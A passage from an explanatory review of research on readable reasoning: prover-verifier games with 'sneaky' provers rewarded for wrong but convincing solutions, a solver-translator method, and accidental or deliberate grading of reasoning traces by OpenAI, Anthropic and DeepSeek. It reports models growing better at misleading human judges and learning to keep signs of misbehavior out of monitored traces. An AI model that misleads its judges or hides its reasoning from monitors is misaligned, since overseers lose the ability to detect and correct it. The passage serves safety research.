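1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
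2. The prover learned by reinforcement learning to play one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting solutions just because they look good. The prover's solutions became clearer and better structured, although nobody specified their form.

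The researchers then gave people a limited time to judge the solutions. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, while a prover trained only for right answers wrote solutions they found hard to judge. This is better evidence of readability than any automatic score discussed above. But people also became worse at catching the sneaky solutions, so the same training also made the model better at misleading them.

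The method also made the model less accurate. The prover solved about 60 percent of the problems, while a model trained only for right answers solved 80 percent. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find right answers, and a translator rewrites its solutions so a small verifier can check them. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 percent. A single prover trained in roughly the older way reached 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee caution that this prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They did not test the translations with people.

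Dividing the work between a solver and a translator helps a person check an answer but doesn't reveal how the solver found it. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the original, so the translator can replace a confused or dishonest argument with a clean one. Anyone looking for signs of bad intentions would still have to read the solver's own trace.

Another possibility is to let a model develop new conventions with a person, as Vaduguru and colleagues did by training language models on pairs of better and worse conversations. The person can read the resulting shorthand because they were there when it formed, but a safety monitor who reads the text later might have as much trouble with it as a new Hanabi partner has with a finesse. Involving people would also be far too slow for the number of traces that a reasoning model writes during training.

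### Developers' policies on grading traces

If developers reward a model for how its traces look, it may learn to keep signs of misbehavior out of them without behaving any better. For this reason, OpenAI says it still aims not to grade traces during reinforcement learning. It restated this policy in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* after discovering that it had accidentally violated the policy. In some training runs, the language models that scored outputs could also see the traces, though GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the traces less useful for monitoring, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

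The safety organization Redwood Research reviewed the evidence and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* adds that Anthropic also accidentally graded traces while training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek deliberately graded traces when training R1. Its helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but its harmlessness reward also covered the trace.

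Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on being able to monitor reasoning traces, so protecting them was not a top priority for the company. It also warns that if developers use traces from the affected models to start training later ones, those models could partly inherit any tendency to hide their reasoning. A penalty that used a model with this inherited tendency as its reference would help preserve it.
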